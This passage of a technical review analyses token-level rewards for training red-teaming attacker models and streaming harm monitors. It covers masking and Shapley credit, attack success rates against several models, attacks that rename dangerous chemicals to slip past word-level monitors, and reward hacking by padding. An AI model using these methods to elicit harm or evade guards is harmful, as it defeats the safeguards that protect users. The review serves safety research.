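$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}$$

$L_{\text{tok}}$ penalises wrong token labels and $L_{\text{hol}}$ penalises a wrong label for the whole answer, which a second output predicts at the last token. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The third part links the two outputs. With $c_{\text{hol}}$ for the predicted harm of the whole answer and $c_{\text{tok}}$ for the highest token score,

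$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}})$$

If the whole answer scores 0.9 but its highest-scoring token scores only 0.2, this penalty is 1.27. If that token scores 0.9 instead, the penalty drops to 0.09. The paper presents the term as requiring both that a harmful answer contain at least one harmful token and that a harmless answer contain none, but the formula enforces only the first requirement. An answer with a whole-text score of 0.1 and a token at 0.9 incurs a penalty of just 0.01, so $L_{\text{tok}}$ has to prevent stray harmful tokens in harmless answers.

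The monitor stops an answer after flagging a set number of tokens as suspicious (four in the main results). On average, it stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens. All three sizes of the monitor scored above 95 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers.

The same experiment suggests that an ordinary guard run on unfinished text can make a poor token reward. A 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on complete answers had a macro F1 of 92.8 on complete answers, but 78.6 when it judged them as they were being written, because about a third of the answers it flagged as harmful were harmless. The monitor of the same size scored 97.5.

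### What a part-of-speech label can mean

None of these results shows that the marked words are the harmful ones. To compare the three labelling methods, Li, Sheng and colleagues trained a monitor on each and measured how well it classified whole answers. The grammar rule scored highest, with a macro F1 of 97.9, against 92.8 for deletion and 89.9 for the difference in probabilities. They didn't compare the labels with tokens that people had marked. The comparison also doesn't include a monitor trained with every word in a harmful sentence marked, which would have shown whether the grammar rule improves the score.

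If a burglary plan includes the line "Wait until the guard leaves the building", the rule marks "wait", "guard", "leaves" and "building", none of which is harmful, and skips "until", which carries the timing. The label's information about harm comes from a language model's judgment that the sentence was harmful. Skipping some word classes probably helps the monitor ignore words that appear everywhere. An attacker rewarded for the sum of these token scores could increase its reward simply by getting the target to write longer sentences with more nouns.

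*SentGuard* (2026) avoids this kind of false precision by scoring an answer only at the end of each sentence, because checking after every token often means judging incomplete text.

The labels have had one trial as a training signal, for making a model safer. Li, Sheng and colleagues started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. In their version, the monitor scores each token of the rejected answer, and training pushes down the high-scoring tokens hardest. GPT-4.1 then rated the trained models' answers for harmlessness from 1 to 10, with 10 the safest:

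| Type of prompt | Before training | Ordinary DPO | Token-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Crime | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Emotional harm | 2.3 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| Physical harm | 3.9 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Insults | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.6 |

The paper concludes that token weighting gives higher harmlessness. This is true for most categories, but much of the gain comes from emotional harm. On physical harm, the token-weighted model did no better than the untrained one. Perhaps the labels work better for abusive language, where much of the harm is in single words, than for instructions, though this is a guess. The two methods also used different settings for how closely the model had to stay to its starting point, so the weighting may not explain all of the difference.

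### Token scores without token labels

Token labels can be hard to interpret, and two methods from 2026 do without them. Both score each token using a model's internal activations and learn only from labels for whole texts.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. For every text in a set of safe and unsafe examples, they record each feature's highest value at any token. They then score feature $j$ by how well it separates the two groups:

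$$s_j = \frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_{\text{safe}}}$$

A feature that averages 2.0 on unsafe texts and 0.5 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.25, gets a score of $s_j = 1.5/0.75 = 2$. The method keeps the highest-scoring features, typically 32. A token's risk is the sum of these features' activations at that token, each multiplied by its $s_j$. This is close to a local score, although the activations also reflect the preceding text. It has no upper limit and isn't a probability, so it would need rescaling before use as a reward.

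On three benchmarks of harmful answers, *NExT-Guard* reports an average F1 of 84.3, against 77.0 for the best streaming classifier trained on token labels. The lead comes entirely from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the token-trained classifier scored 63.7. The token-trained classifier scored 3.4 points higher on one of the other benchmarks and 0.2 points lower on the other.

In the more relevant experiment, Fang and colleagues had people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 answers, then compared the first marked token with the point where each classifier raised an alarm. *NExT-Guard*'s alarms were distributed through the answers much like the human marks. Qwen3Guard's streaming model and the FineHarm monitor tended to raise alarms earlier, which Fang and colleagues attribute to overreacting to keywords.

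That explanation may be right for the FineHarm monitor, whose labels are meant to be local. But a classifier trained to forecast should flag an answer before the harm appears, and Qwen3Guard's labels come partly from forecasts. The test also compares overall distributions, which can match even when the flags in individual answers are in the wrong place. The researchers chose answers in which the unsafe passages were easy to find, so the test leaves out cases where people would disagree.

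*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIREN, which averages a model's activations over all the tokens of a text. It picks out the neurons in each layer that best predict harm, and a small network combines their averages into a score. To score an unfinished answer, it averages over the tokens so far. An average means much the same thing at any length, which may be why SIREN works on unfinished text when the classifier in the FineHarm experiment didn't.

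Averaging makes it harder to assign credit to individual tokens. The fifth token contributes a fifth of the average when it is added, while the hundredth contributes only a hundredth. The same harmful phrase will therefore tend to move the score less in a long answer than in a short one, and the change in score at each token would reflect the token's position as well as its harm.

Jiao and colleagues tested SIREN on reasoning traces (the working that some models write before they answer) in which people had marked the unsafe passage. By the end of that passage, SIREN had caught more of the harmful traces than Qwen3Guard's streaming model, and it kept its lead over the next 256 tokens. The paper offers one worked example to show that SIREN's score was low before the unsafe passage began, which these detection results don't show.

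### Does harm have a location?

All these tests assume that people can identify which part of a text is harmful, as they often can with insults. In 2021, SemEval, an annual competition in language processing, included a "toxic spans" task whose labels mark toxic text character by character. Li, Sheng and colleagues point out that human-written datasets like this one consist mostly of texts under 200 words, which don't look much like a chatbot's answers. These datasets also suit a kind of harm that can lie entirely in one word.

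Annotators need detailed rules before they can rate words for harm. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to rate single words, each shown beside a harmful request, on a three-point scale. A word scores 1 if it indicates no harm, 2 if it is related to harm but unspecific, and 3 if it names something concrete, such as a harmful action, tool or material. The instructions tell annotators to "Assess the token itself" and not to borrow harmful meaning from the request. Words such as "use", "include" and "step" always score 1.

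Under the FineHarm rule, those three words would all count as harmful if they appeared as verbs or nouns in a harmful sentence. The two schemes give opposite labels to some of the most common words in instructions, though neither is simply mistaken. FineHarm labels a word by the sentence it appears in, while Yang and colleagues label it by its meaning in isolation.

Two annotators agreed on 94% of the 100 words that both rated, under a rule that allowed some tolerance. This result is encouraging and shows that people can apply a detailed rulebook to isolated words. But the words came from a model's internal activations, not from an answer, so the result doesn't show whether people would agree about where the harm lies in a page of instructions.

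In the same study, identifying a word's role required context. A separate automatic step sorted the relevant words into six roles, including harmful goal, practical means, recognition of danger and safety measure. A term for breaking into computers can fall under several of these, depending on the request.

Rating words one at a time cannot work for some answers. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks in which the target is told to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless ones. Every word of the answer then looks harmless, and the harm is visible only to someone who has also read the prompt. A local score, which judges each word by itself, would stay near zero throughout such an answer, while a prefix score that includes the prompt could still rise. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against a system that checked prompts and answers separately, and two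 in 226,000 against a classifier that read each answer together with its prompt.

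## How is one harm score divided among the tokens of an attack?

A streaming classifier scores the target's words, but training can change only the attacker's. To reward each word of the attacker's message, a system has to work out how much that word contributed to the result. Belaire and colleagues do this by hiding words in the message and measuring how the score changes. Nearly all the direct evidence on token-level credit in red teaming comes from their work.

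The attacker has two parts, a planner and a writer. The planner reads the conversation and the goal, then produces a short instruction for the next message, called a guide. The writer reads the conversation and the guide, then produces the message token by token. The token-level rewards are used to train the writer. The target sees the whole conversation so far, so earlier messages can make it more likely to refuse. At each turn, the planner's reward is the harm of the target's answer minus the harm of the attacker's message, plus the discounted reward expected from later turns.

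### The value of a whole message

The calculation starts with $R$, the probability that a guard model such as Llama Guard gives to "unsafe" for one text, given the text before it. Write $s$ for the conversation so far, $g$ for the guide, $a$ for the attacker's message and $v$ for the target's answer. The value of the message is

$$G(a) = R(v \mid s, a) - R(a \mid s) + J(g, a)$$

The last term is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the guide and the message. Belaire and colleagues added it to make the writer follow the plan. Without it, the writer might settle on a message that works well for a single turn. If the answer scores 0.90, the message scores 0.20 and the similarity is 0.60, then $G$ is 1.30.

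All three terms have the same weight, so a message can have a high value without causing any harm. Take two invented messages written for the same guide:

| | Harm of answer | Harm of message | Similarity to guide | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the guide closely, gets a refusal | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Paraphrases loosely, gets a harmful answer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The refused message has the higher value. The planner gets no reward for similarity, so it should eventually stop producing guides that lead to refusals, but the writer is less likely to change.

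The first version of the paper defines $R$ as the probability of "safe", and the revision changes this to "unsafe". The two probabilities add up to about 1, so swapping them reverses the sign of the first two terms in $G$. An attacker trained on the first definition would be rewarded for writing harmful messages that get safe answers. The first version reports high success rates, so the mistake was probably in the text and not in the code.

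### Hiding one token

The simplest form of credit compares the message's value with and without a token. With $a \setminus i$ for the message with a blank in place of token $i$, the token's marginal contribution is

$$r_i = G(a) - G(a \setminus i)$$

The blank keeps its position, so the message stays the same length. The calculation happens after the target has answered, and both values of $G$ use that same answer. Writing out the terms gives

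$$r_i = \big[R(v \mid s,a) - R(v \mid s, a \setminus i)\big] - \big[R(a \mid s) - R(a \setminus i \mid s)\big] + \big[J(g,a) - J(g, a \setminus i)\big]$$

A token therefore gains credit if including it raises the guard's harm score for the answer or brings the message closer to the guide, and loses credit if including it raises the guard's harm score for the message.

These credits are immediate rewards, and a critic then adds its estimate of the discounted rewards from later tokens. Training can therefore make an early token more likely even if it receives no credit itself, provided it tends to lead to tokens that do.

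### Hiding tokens in pairs

Hiding one token at a time doesn't work well when two tokens do the same job. Belaire and colleagues give the example "Mutiny the pirate and steal his ship". Either "Mutiny" or "steal" is enough to make the sentence sound hostile, so hiding only one of them changes little. The paper gives no scores for the sentence, so suppose that the guard assigns these:

| Text | Harm score |
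|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0.90 |
| Without "Mutiny" | 0.85 |
| Without "steal" | 0.84 |
| Without both | 0.10 |

Suppose also that the other two terms of $G$ stay fixed. The message's own harm enters $G$ with a minus sign, so hiding "steal" alone gives a credit of

$$-0.90 - (-0.84) = -0.06$$

Hiding both words gives −0.90 − (−0.10) = −0.80. The two results average −0.43, about seven times the credit from hiding "steal" alone.

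The credit is negative because the attacker is supposed to get harmful answers from the target without sounding harmful itself, and "steal" makes its message sound more harmful. If the four numbers were scores for the target's answer instead, the same arithmetic would give "steal" a credit of +0.43.

The general formula averages over every mask that hides token $i$, either alone or with one other token. With $M_i$ for that set of masks:

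$$r_i = \frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{m \in M_i} \big[G(a) - G(a \setminus m)\big]$$

A token's credit depends on how many other tokens are included in the calculation, even if the word and the sentence stay the same. Suppose "ship" is added, and hiding it never changes the score. "Steal" now has three masks, with results of −0.06 alone, −0.80 with "Mutiny" and −0.06 with "ship", so its credit shrinks to −0.31.

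Hiding tokens in pairs also doesn't work when three tokens have the same effect. If a message expresses a hostile idea three times, hiding any two expressions leaves the third, so the score barely changes. This could easily happen within a single word, since a language model may split an unusual word like "Mutiny" into several tokens.

### Choosing which tokens to hide

A 40-token message has 40 single tokens and 780 pairs, which makes 820 masks. The guard has to rescore the message and the answer for each mask. Belaire and colleagues reduce this computation by keeping only the $k$ tokens that receive the most attention when Llama Guard processes the message. With $k = 8$, this leaves 8 single tokens and 28 pairs, or 36 masks.

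The formula is undefined for the remaining tokens because no mask includes them, so $M_i$ is empty and the average divides by zero. The natural fix is to give them zero credit, but then 32 of the 40 tokens get no immediate reward, and the reward is much less dense than its name suggests.

A language model uses attention to draw on other tokens as it processes each one. Attention weights show how much it draws on each token, but they are an unreliable measure of importance. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that across a range of language tasks the weights often didn't correlate with importance as measured by gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input), and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reached a similar conclusion by erasing parts of a model's internal representation,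 and calls the weights "only noisy predictors" of importance.

Neither result rules out using attention to choose candidates. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, notes that the tokens with the highest weights generally influence the output more than those with the lowest. It also reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter found it difficult to train models with very different attention weights, and that the difficulty depended on the task. Most of this debate concerned older and smaller networks than Llama Guard.

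Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) ran the closest modern test in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They hid parts of a language model's input, measured how much less likely the model became to produce its original response, and checked whether attention weights predicted the effect. Averaging the weights over all attention heads (the units that compute attention within each layer) predicted it well for some models but poorly for others, such as Phi-3.5-mini. They got much better results by learning how much to rely on each head. This took about 64,000 runs of the model, but afterwards, scoring a new text took less computation than one run and was about as accurate as hiding many combinations of tokens.

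Nobody appears to have tested whether simple attention works for Llama Guard. Preselection is less demanding than credit assignment, because the important tokens only need to be somewhere in the top $k$. But it relies on the guard's attention as the guard processes the attacker's message, and a word that changes the target's behaviour may get little of that attention. For example, a polite phrase that makes a refusal less likely could miss the top $k$ and get no credit, even if the rest of the formula worked well.

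A result in the paper's appendix suggests that attention-based selection may not matter much, although it concerns a different step. One version of the planner picks a few tokens from the conversation as the topic of the next attack. Belaire and colleagues found that choosing these tokens by attention worked about as well as choosing them by masking. Choosing them at random also did about as well in the final tests, though training was less stable.

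### Shares that add up to the whole

Equal shares and decaying rewards need no masks, but they differ in total reward as well as in where they put it. For the forty-token message that scored 0.9, the equal shares add up to 0.9, while the decaying rewards add up to about 15.7 if each is 95% of the next. The decaying scheme encourages longer attacks because a longer message with the same score gets a larger total.

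*S2T-RLHF* (2026), a method for training language models on human preferences, divides the reward among a text's sentences and then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. If two sentences have shares of 70% and 30%, a reward of 0.9 becomes 0.63 and 0.27. The token weights can't be negative, and whether training makes tokens more or less likely depends on the whole text. Every token in a better-than-average text therefore becomes more likely, including any that made the text worse. Masking can do better here because it can give a token negative credit within a successful message.

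Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, allow negative credit and still add up to the total. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty text in every possible order, and recording how much the score changes when token $i$ arrives. The token's Shapley value is the average change:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

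Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens, $S$ is a set of tokens already present, and $v(S)$ is the score of the text containing only those tokens. Applied to three words of the pirate sentence, with the other words always present and the same minus sign as before, the methods give:

| Word | Hiding it alone | Average over singles and pairs | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mutiny" | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.395 |
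| "steal" | −0.06 | −0.31 | −0.405 |
| "ship" | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to −0.80, exactly the change from hiding all three words. The values from hiding single words add up to only −0.11, and those from averaging over single words and pairs add up to about −0.64. Hiding "ship" has no effect, but the average still gives it negative credit because some of the masks that hide it also hide one of the hostile words.

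Whether the credits add up affects what the attacker learns. The pirate sentence scores 0.90. Another message might also score 0.90 but drop to 0.10 when one word is hidden. Hiding single words gives this second message a total penalty of −0.80, against −0.11 for the pirate sentence. Training would therefore strongly favour the pirate sentence, which has two hostile words, even though the guard gives both messages the same score. Hiding pairs of words makes the penalties more similar, but the problem returns when a message has three hostile words.

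*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values as rewards for training ordinary language models, not attackers. It proves that this leaves the best possible policy unchanged, because every finished text earns the same total reward as before. Belaire and colleagues' method has no such guarantee, because its credits don't add up to the value of the message.

The exact calculation is infeasible for most texts, since 40 tokens have about a trillion subsets. Cao and colleagues therefore group tokens into phrases or sentences when a response is long. They also treat distant groups as single blocks, an approximation that makes computation grow with the square of the number of units instead of exponentially. Even so, scoring every token gave less improvement per hour of computing than a faster method based on attention, while scoring phrases gave more. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026), which uses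 Shapley values to divide a reward among several candidate answers, similarly notes that many token-level rewards need extra models or repeated sampling, which makes training considerably more complex.

In three training tasks, each with five runs, the trained models got these average scores from the reward model:

| Task | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
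| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The scores came from the same kind of reward model that supplied the training reward, so higher scores don't necessarily mean better texts. But separate language-model judges preferred the Shapley-trained models to those rewarded only at the end in 61.2% of comparisons on summaries and 56.3% on instructions. Splitting the reward equally among tokens did worse than a single final reward on instructions, so giving every token a reward doesn't help by itself.

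In all three tasks, the reward model scores text that the trained model wrote. In red teaming, the most important score is for text from a different model, the target, and this score is harder to divide among the attacker's tokens.

### The answer stays fixed

Belaire and colleagues hide a token, then have the guard rescore the target's original answer alongside the altered message. The target doesn't generate a new answer. The result therefore shows how much the guard's score for that answer depends on the hidden token, which may be quite different from how much the target's behaviour depended on it.

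Suppose one word in a message persuades the target to comply, and that without it the target would have refused. The guard might give these scores, again invented:

| Part of $G$ | With the word | Without the word | Effect on credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of the same answer | 0.97 | 0.96 | +0.01 |
| Harm of the message | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Similarity to the guide | 0.70 | 0.62 | +0.08 |

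The formula gives almost no credit (−0.01) to the word responsible for the attack's success. The answer is plainly harmful whichever message comes before it, so the guard's score barely changes. If the target had been given the altered message, it would have refused, and the refusal might have scored 0.02. The first row would then contribute +0.95, and the word's credit would be +0.93.

The problem affects whole messages too. The guard will probably score a refusal near 0 and a blatantly harmful answer near 1, whichever word is hidden. The answer's score then cancels out in the subtraction, so the writer's token rewards may be about the same for a failed attack as for a successful one. The remaining reward is mostly for sounding harmless and following the guide. Guard scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes this cancellation more likely.

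All of this follows from the formula, but nobody has published measurements of how much each part contributes to the rewards in practice. The answer's part won't always vanish, because some answers are only harmful in context. "Yes, that would work" might score 0.9 after one question and 0.1 after another, so hiding the right word in the message would change the score a lot. Even then, the credit goes to words that help the guard recognise the harm, which may not be the words that led the target to cause it.

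Cohen-Wang and colleagues also keep the answer fixed when they hide tokens, but they put a different question to a different model. They ask the model that wrote the answer how likely it would be to write the same answer again:

$$\log p_{\text{target}}(v \mid s, a) - \log p_{\text{target}}(v \mid s, a \setminus i)$$

In the example above, hiding the persuasive word would make the harmful answer much less likely, so the word would get a lot of credit. This is closer to what an attacker needs to know, but it still doesn't measure harm. If a certain word were hidden, the target might write an equally harmful answer with different wording, and the formula would treat that as a large effect. The formula also needs access to the target's probabilities, as Du and colleagues' reward does. Querying the target again after hiding each token avoids both problems but takes much more computation.

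Masking also keeps the rest of the message fixed, so it measures a word's value in a sentence that is already complete. If token 12 is "steal", hiding it leaves "his ship" in place, although the attacker would probably have continued differently after a different verb. Zhang's definition of credit accounts for this by letting the attacker finish the message again from each alternative, so it measures the value of the choice when the attacker made it.

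### Scoring a message with gaps

Masking also assumes that the guard can reliably score a message with missing words. Guards learn from ordinary prompts and answers, which rarely contain blanks in place of verbs. If hiding "steal" lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.84, the drop is small enough to come from either the loss of the word's meaning or the oddness of the resulting sentence.

Cao and colleagues face the same difficulty and fill the missing positions with empty spaces. They list as a limitation their assumption that a reward model can meaningfully score partial text. Ideally, they write, the trained model would fill in the missing parts several times, and the reward would be the average score of the completed texts. The reward model would then score normal sentences, but this requires generating many more texts.

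Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid filler by making the model's attention skip the hidden tokens. The model still processes a sentence with missing words, but without a run of blanks in their place.

In the FineHarm experiment, a classifier trained on complete answers did much worse on unfinished ones. This is indirect evidence that guards may also misjudge attack messages with some words masked. Masked messages may be harder to classify than unfinished ones because they look less like normal text, or easier because most of the words are still there. Nobody has tested how guards respond to masked attack messages, so there is no estimate of how much noise masking adds to the token rewards.

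### What the ablations measure

Belaire and colleagues compared their credit scheme with three alternatives: hiding single tokens only, equal shares, and rewards that decay towards the start of the message. Their scheme, which also hides pairs of tokens, did best, and they conclude that interactions between tokens are necessary for good performance. But they report this comparison only as training curves, without success rates for each scheme.

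This is still the most direct evidence that masking helps, and it's a little surprising given the fixed-answer problem. Equal shares pass the answer's full score on to the writer, while masking may cancel most of it. The curves can't separate several possible explanations. Perhaps the guard's verdicts depend on the message more than the examples above suggest. A reward for following the guide may be all the writer needs, because the planner does the strategic work. The schemes also differ in how much total reward they give, which could matter too.

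The larger ablation gives the writer blank guides, which cuts the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 97.0% to 35.0% in the first version of the paper. This drop shows that the guides matter a great deal, but it isn't evidence that token-level rewards matter, because the full method and the ablation both use them.

The full comparison, on goals from HarmBench, covers four targets. An attack counts as a success if any of up to 30 answers is harmful:

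| System | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral-8x22B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, guides from templates | 97.0% | 89.1% | 90.0% | 43.5% |
| Full system, guides revised by a language model | 97.0% | 87.0% | 90.0% | 55.0% |
| Writer with blank guides | 35.0% | 24.5% | 38.0% | 12.5% |
| Ferret | 82.5% | 81.7% | 50.5% | 18.7% |
| WildTeaming | 76.1% | 45.7% | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| PAIR | 52.5% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 12.5% |

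The last three rows show earlier attack methods. Ferret rewrites prompts and keeps those predicted most likely to succeed, WildTeaming combines tactics collected from real users, and PAIR has a language model revise its attack after each response. None of them uses token-level rewards, yet each does at least as well as the writer without a planner on all four targets.

That comparison is a bit unfair because the writer was trained to follow guides and then tested with blank ones. A writer trained without a planner from the start might have done better. The paper also suggests that its token-level critic contributes to its lead over methods that score whole messages, but no row in the table isolates that contribution. Testing it would require comparing the full system's success rate with that of a version that has the same planner but a writer trained on one score per message.

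The tables give averages without showing how much results vary between runs. The gap between 97% and 35% is too large for the omission to matter much, but it would matter when comparing credit schemes, where the differences are likely to be smaller.

### Who counted the successes?

In their success rates, Belaire and colleagues count an episode as a success if any response is "toxic", but they never say which model or person decides. It's reasonable to suspect that the guard that supplies the reward also counted the successes, since it is the only judge of responses in the setup they describe, but they don't confirm this.

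If the same guard provided the training reward and judged the final attacks, the success rates partly measure how well the attacker learned to get high scores from that guard. An attacker that found a type of harmless answer the guard labels "unsafe" would gain both reward and recorded successes. The earlier methods in the table didn't train against this setup, so they would have had less opportunity to exploit such errors. Perez and colleagues' early attackers had the same weakness, because one classifier was used both to reward them and to measure their success.

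The judge's errors produce more false successes in long conversations. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, each independently. A conversation with 30 harmless answers then has a 45% chance of counting as a success. This would raise the measured success rate of every method, yet some weak methods score far below 45%, so the judge's false alarms are either rarer than this or clustered in certain kinds of conversation. If they cluster, an attacker trained to find those conversations would benefit most.

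The revised paper also reports results separately for each guard used in training. This comparison can show whether the method depends on the quirks of one guard, but only if the same judge scores every attacker and no attacker was trained on that judge. Otherwise, an attacker might score higher because its guard labels answers "unsafe" more readily. Without the judge's name, a reader can't tell how much of the difference between training guards comes from the attacks and how much from the scoring.

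## Does frequent reward train a better attacker than one final score?

Belaire and colleagues' ablations compare several ways of dividing a reward among tokens but don't include a single reward at the end, so they don't show whether frequent reward helps an attacker at all. Other researchers have tested this more directly, though mostly with rewards for each turn or step instead of each token. Much of their evidence comes from models that learn mathematics or operate software.

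These studies use "dense" in two senses. A reward can be more frequent, for example coming after every turn instead of only at the end of the conversation. It can also be more finely graded, so that a near miss might score 0.4 instead of 0. A sparse reward is zero most of the time, either because it comes only at the end or because anything short of full success scores zero.

### Learning when success is rare

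If one attack in a thousand succeeds, and the attacker earns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, all the attacks in a GRPO group of eight will fail 99.2% of the time. Only about one group in 125 then gives the attacker a signal to learn from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, where a model is so unlikely to produce the rewarded text that it may never get a signal at all.

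*Learning to Inject* (2026) calls sparse reward the central obstacle to training attackers for prompt injection. To address this, it uses a feedback model that compares each new attempt with the best one so far and predicts which is more likely to succeed. The probability it gives to the new attempt becomes part of the reward, so two failed attacks can earn different rewards. The weight of this part changes during training, so that it guides the attacker early on but doesn't outweigh real successes once they appear. Before any attack succeeds, the attacker learns to produce attempts that the feedback model scores highly, which may not be the ones that work on the target.

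Intermediate rewards carry this risk in general. *RSPO* (2026), a training method for agents that do simulated household tasks and online shopping, starts from the premise that training on outcomes alone is slow, but intermediate rewards that conflict with the outcome can push the model in the wrong direction.

### Collecting the intermediate reward instead

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to solve math problems. When they rewarded only correct final answers, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added another model's score for each step of the solution, accuracy dropped to 11.2% within one pass through the training questions.

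The model learned to pad its solutions with short, useless steps, some only a word long. The scoring model gave these steps low scores, such as 0.12 or 0.20, but any positive score increases the sum. One padded solution totaled 146, while the reward for a correct answer was 5 in the experiments. An attacker rewarded with the harm score of every answer could similarly raise its total by prolonging a conversation full of mildly harmful answers.

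Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that summing step scores made training collapse almost at once. Steps spent thinking about the problem scored higher than steps spent trying to solve it, so the model learned to think and never solve. They fixed this by crediting each step with the lowest score from that point on, instead of the sum. Training then matched the results of rewarding verified final answers, using 30% as many training steps.

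Taking the minimum score makes sense for a proof, since one wrong step ruins it. It would work badly for a multi-turn attack, because the lowest harm scores often go to harmless-looking opening questions that the attack may depend on.

For agents that act over many steps, the results go both ways. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied how often a model received reward in a text-based game:

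| Algorithm | Reward about every 10 steps | Every 3 steps | Every step or so |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| RLOO | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The most frequent reward did best or tied for best with both PPO and RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. But with PPO, the middle frequency left the model no better than it was before training, so more frequent reward isn't reliably better even within one game.

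In *ACE-SQL* (2026), a model learned to pick the database columns needed to answer a question. A reward for exactly the right set improved it by 2.7 points, while a graded reward for partly right sets improved it by only 0.8 and made the complete system worse. The paper suggests that the graded reward favoured choices that looked sensible but were incomplete.

Comparisons of sparse and dense reward are easy to get wrong when the runs also differ in other settings. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) reports 68% success with sparse reward and 54% with dense reward, but the two runs used different learning rates, and the paper attributes 70% of the gap to that difference.

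### Rewarding changes instead of levels

Padding is much older than language models. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned reward for driving towards a goal and received no penalty for driving away from it. It learned to ride in circles near the starting point.

In Klassen's simplified version, every step subtracts 1 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then give a total of (3 − 1) − 1 = 1, so the bicycle can gain reward forever by going back and forth without reaching the goal. If each step back also subtracts an extra 3, the round trip totals −2, the same as with no bonus.

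Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, which gives every state a number. Each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over an attack of $T$ steps, the added terms come to

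$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each intermediate state is added when the attacker arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. If the final state's potential is 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The attacker can't influence its starting state, so every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy score highest.

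For a conversation, a natural potential is the harm score of the latest answer, starting from 0. Take two invented conversations, with no discounting:

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Sum of scores | Sum of increments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three half-harmful answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| One fully harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Rewarding the attacker with the score of every answer gives the half-harmful conversation a higher total than the fully harmful one. Rewarding only the change in score at each turn reverses this, because the changes add up to the score of the last answer. The rule produces exactly these changes. At the last turn the potential drops to 0, so the rule subtracts the previous answer's score from the ordinary reward for the final answer, which leaves the last change in score.

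The final state's potential has to be 0, or at least something the attacker can't affect, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also points out. Suppose the potential measures how closely the answer matches the topic of the harmful goal, and the designer doesn't reset it to 0 at the end. A refusal that discusses the goal at length might have a harm score of 0 and a topic match of 0.9, for a total of 0.9. A moderately harmful answer with a harm score of 0.5 and a topic match of 0.3 would get 0.8, less than the refusal. With the reset, the totals would be 0 for the refusal and 0.5 for the harmful answer.

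Increments also preserve any flaws in the final score. If the judge gives 1.0 to a harmless last answer, the conversation still earns 1.0. If the model gives a harmful answer at turn two and then refuses, the increments add up to 0, although most evaluations would count the attack as a success. Ending the conversation at the first success avoids the second problem.

### Safe shaping may not be faster

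The theorem is about which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that the attacker will find it sooner. Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses this distinction in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Klassen explains that the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, because every good choice then looks good immediately. But knowing that function would already solve most of the learning problem.

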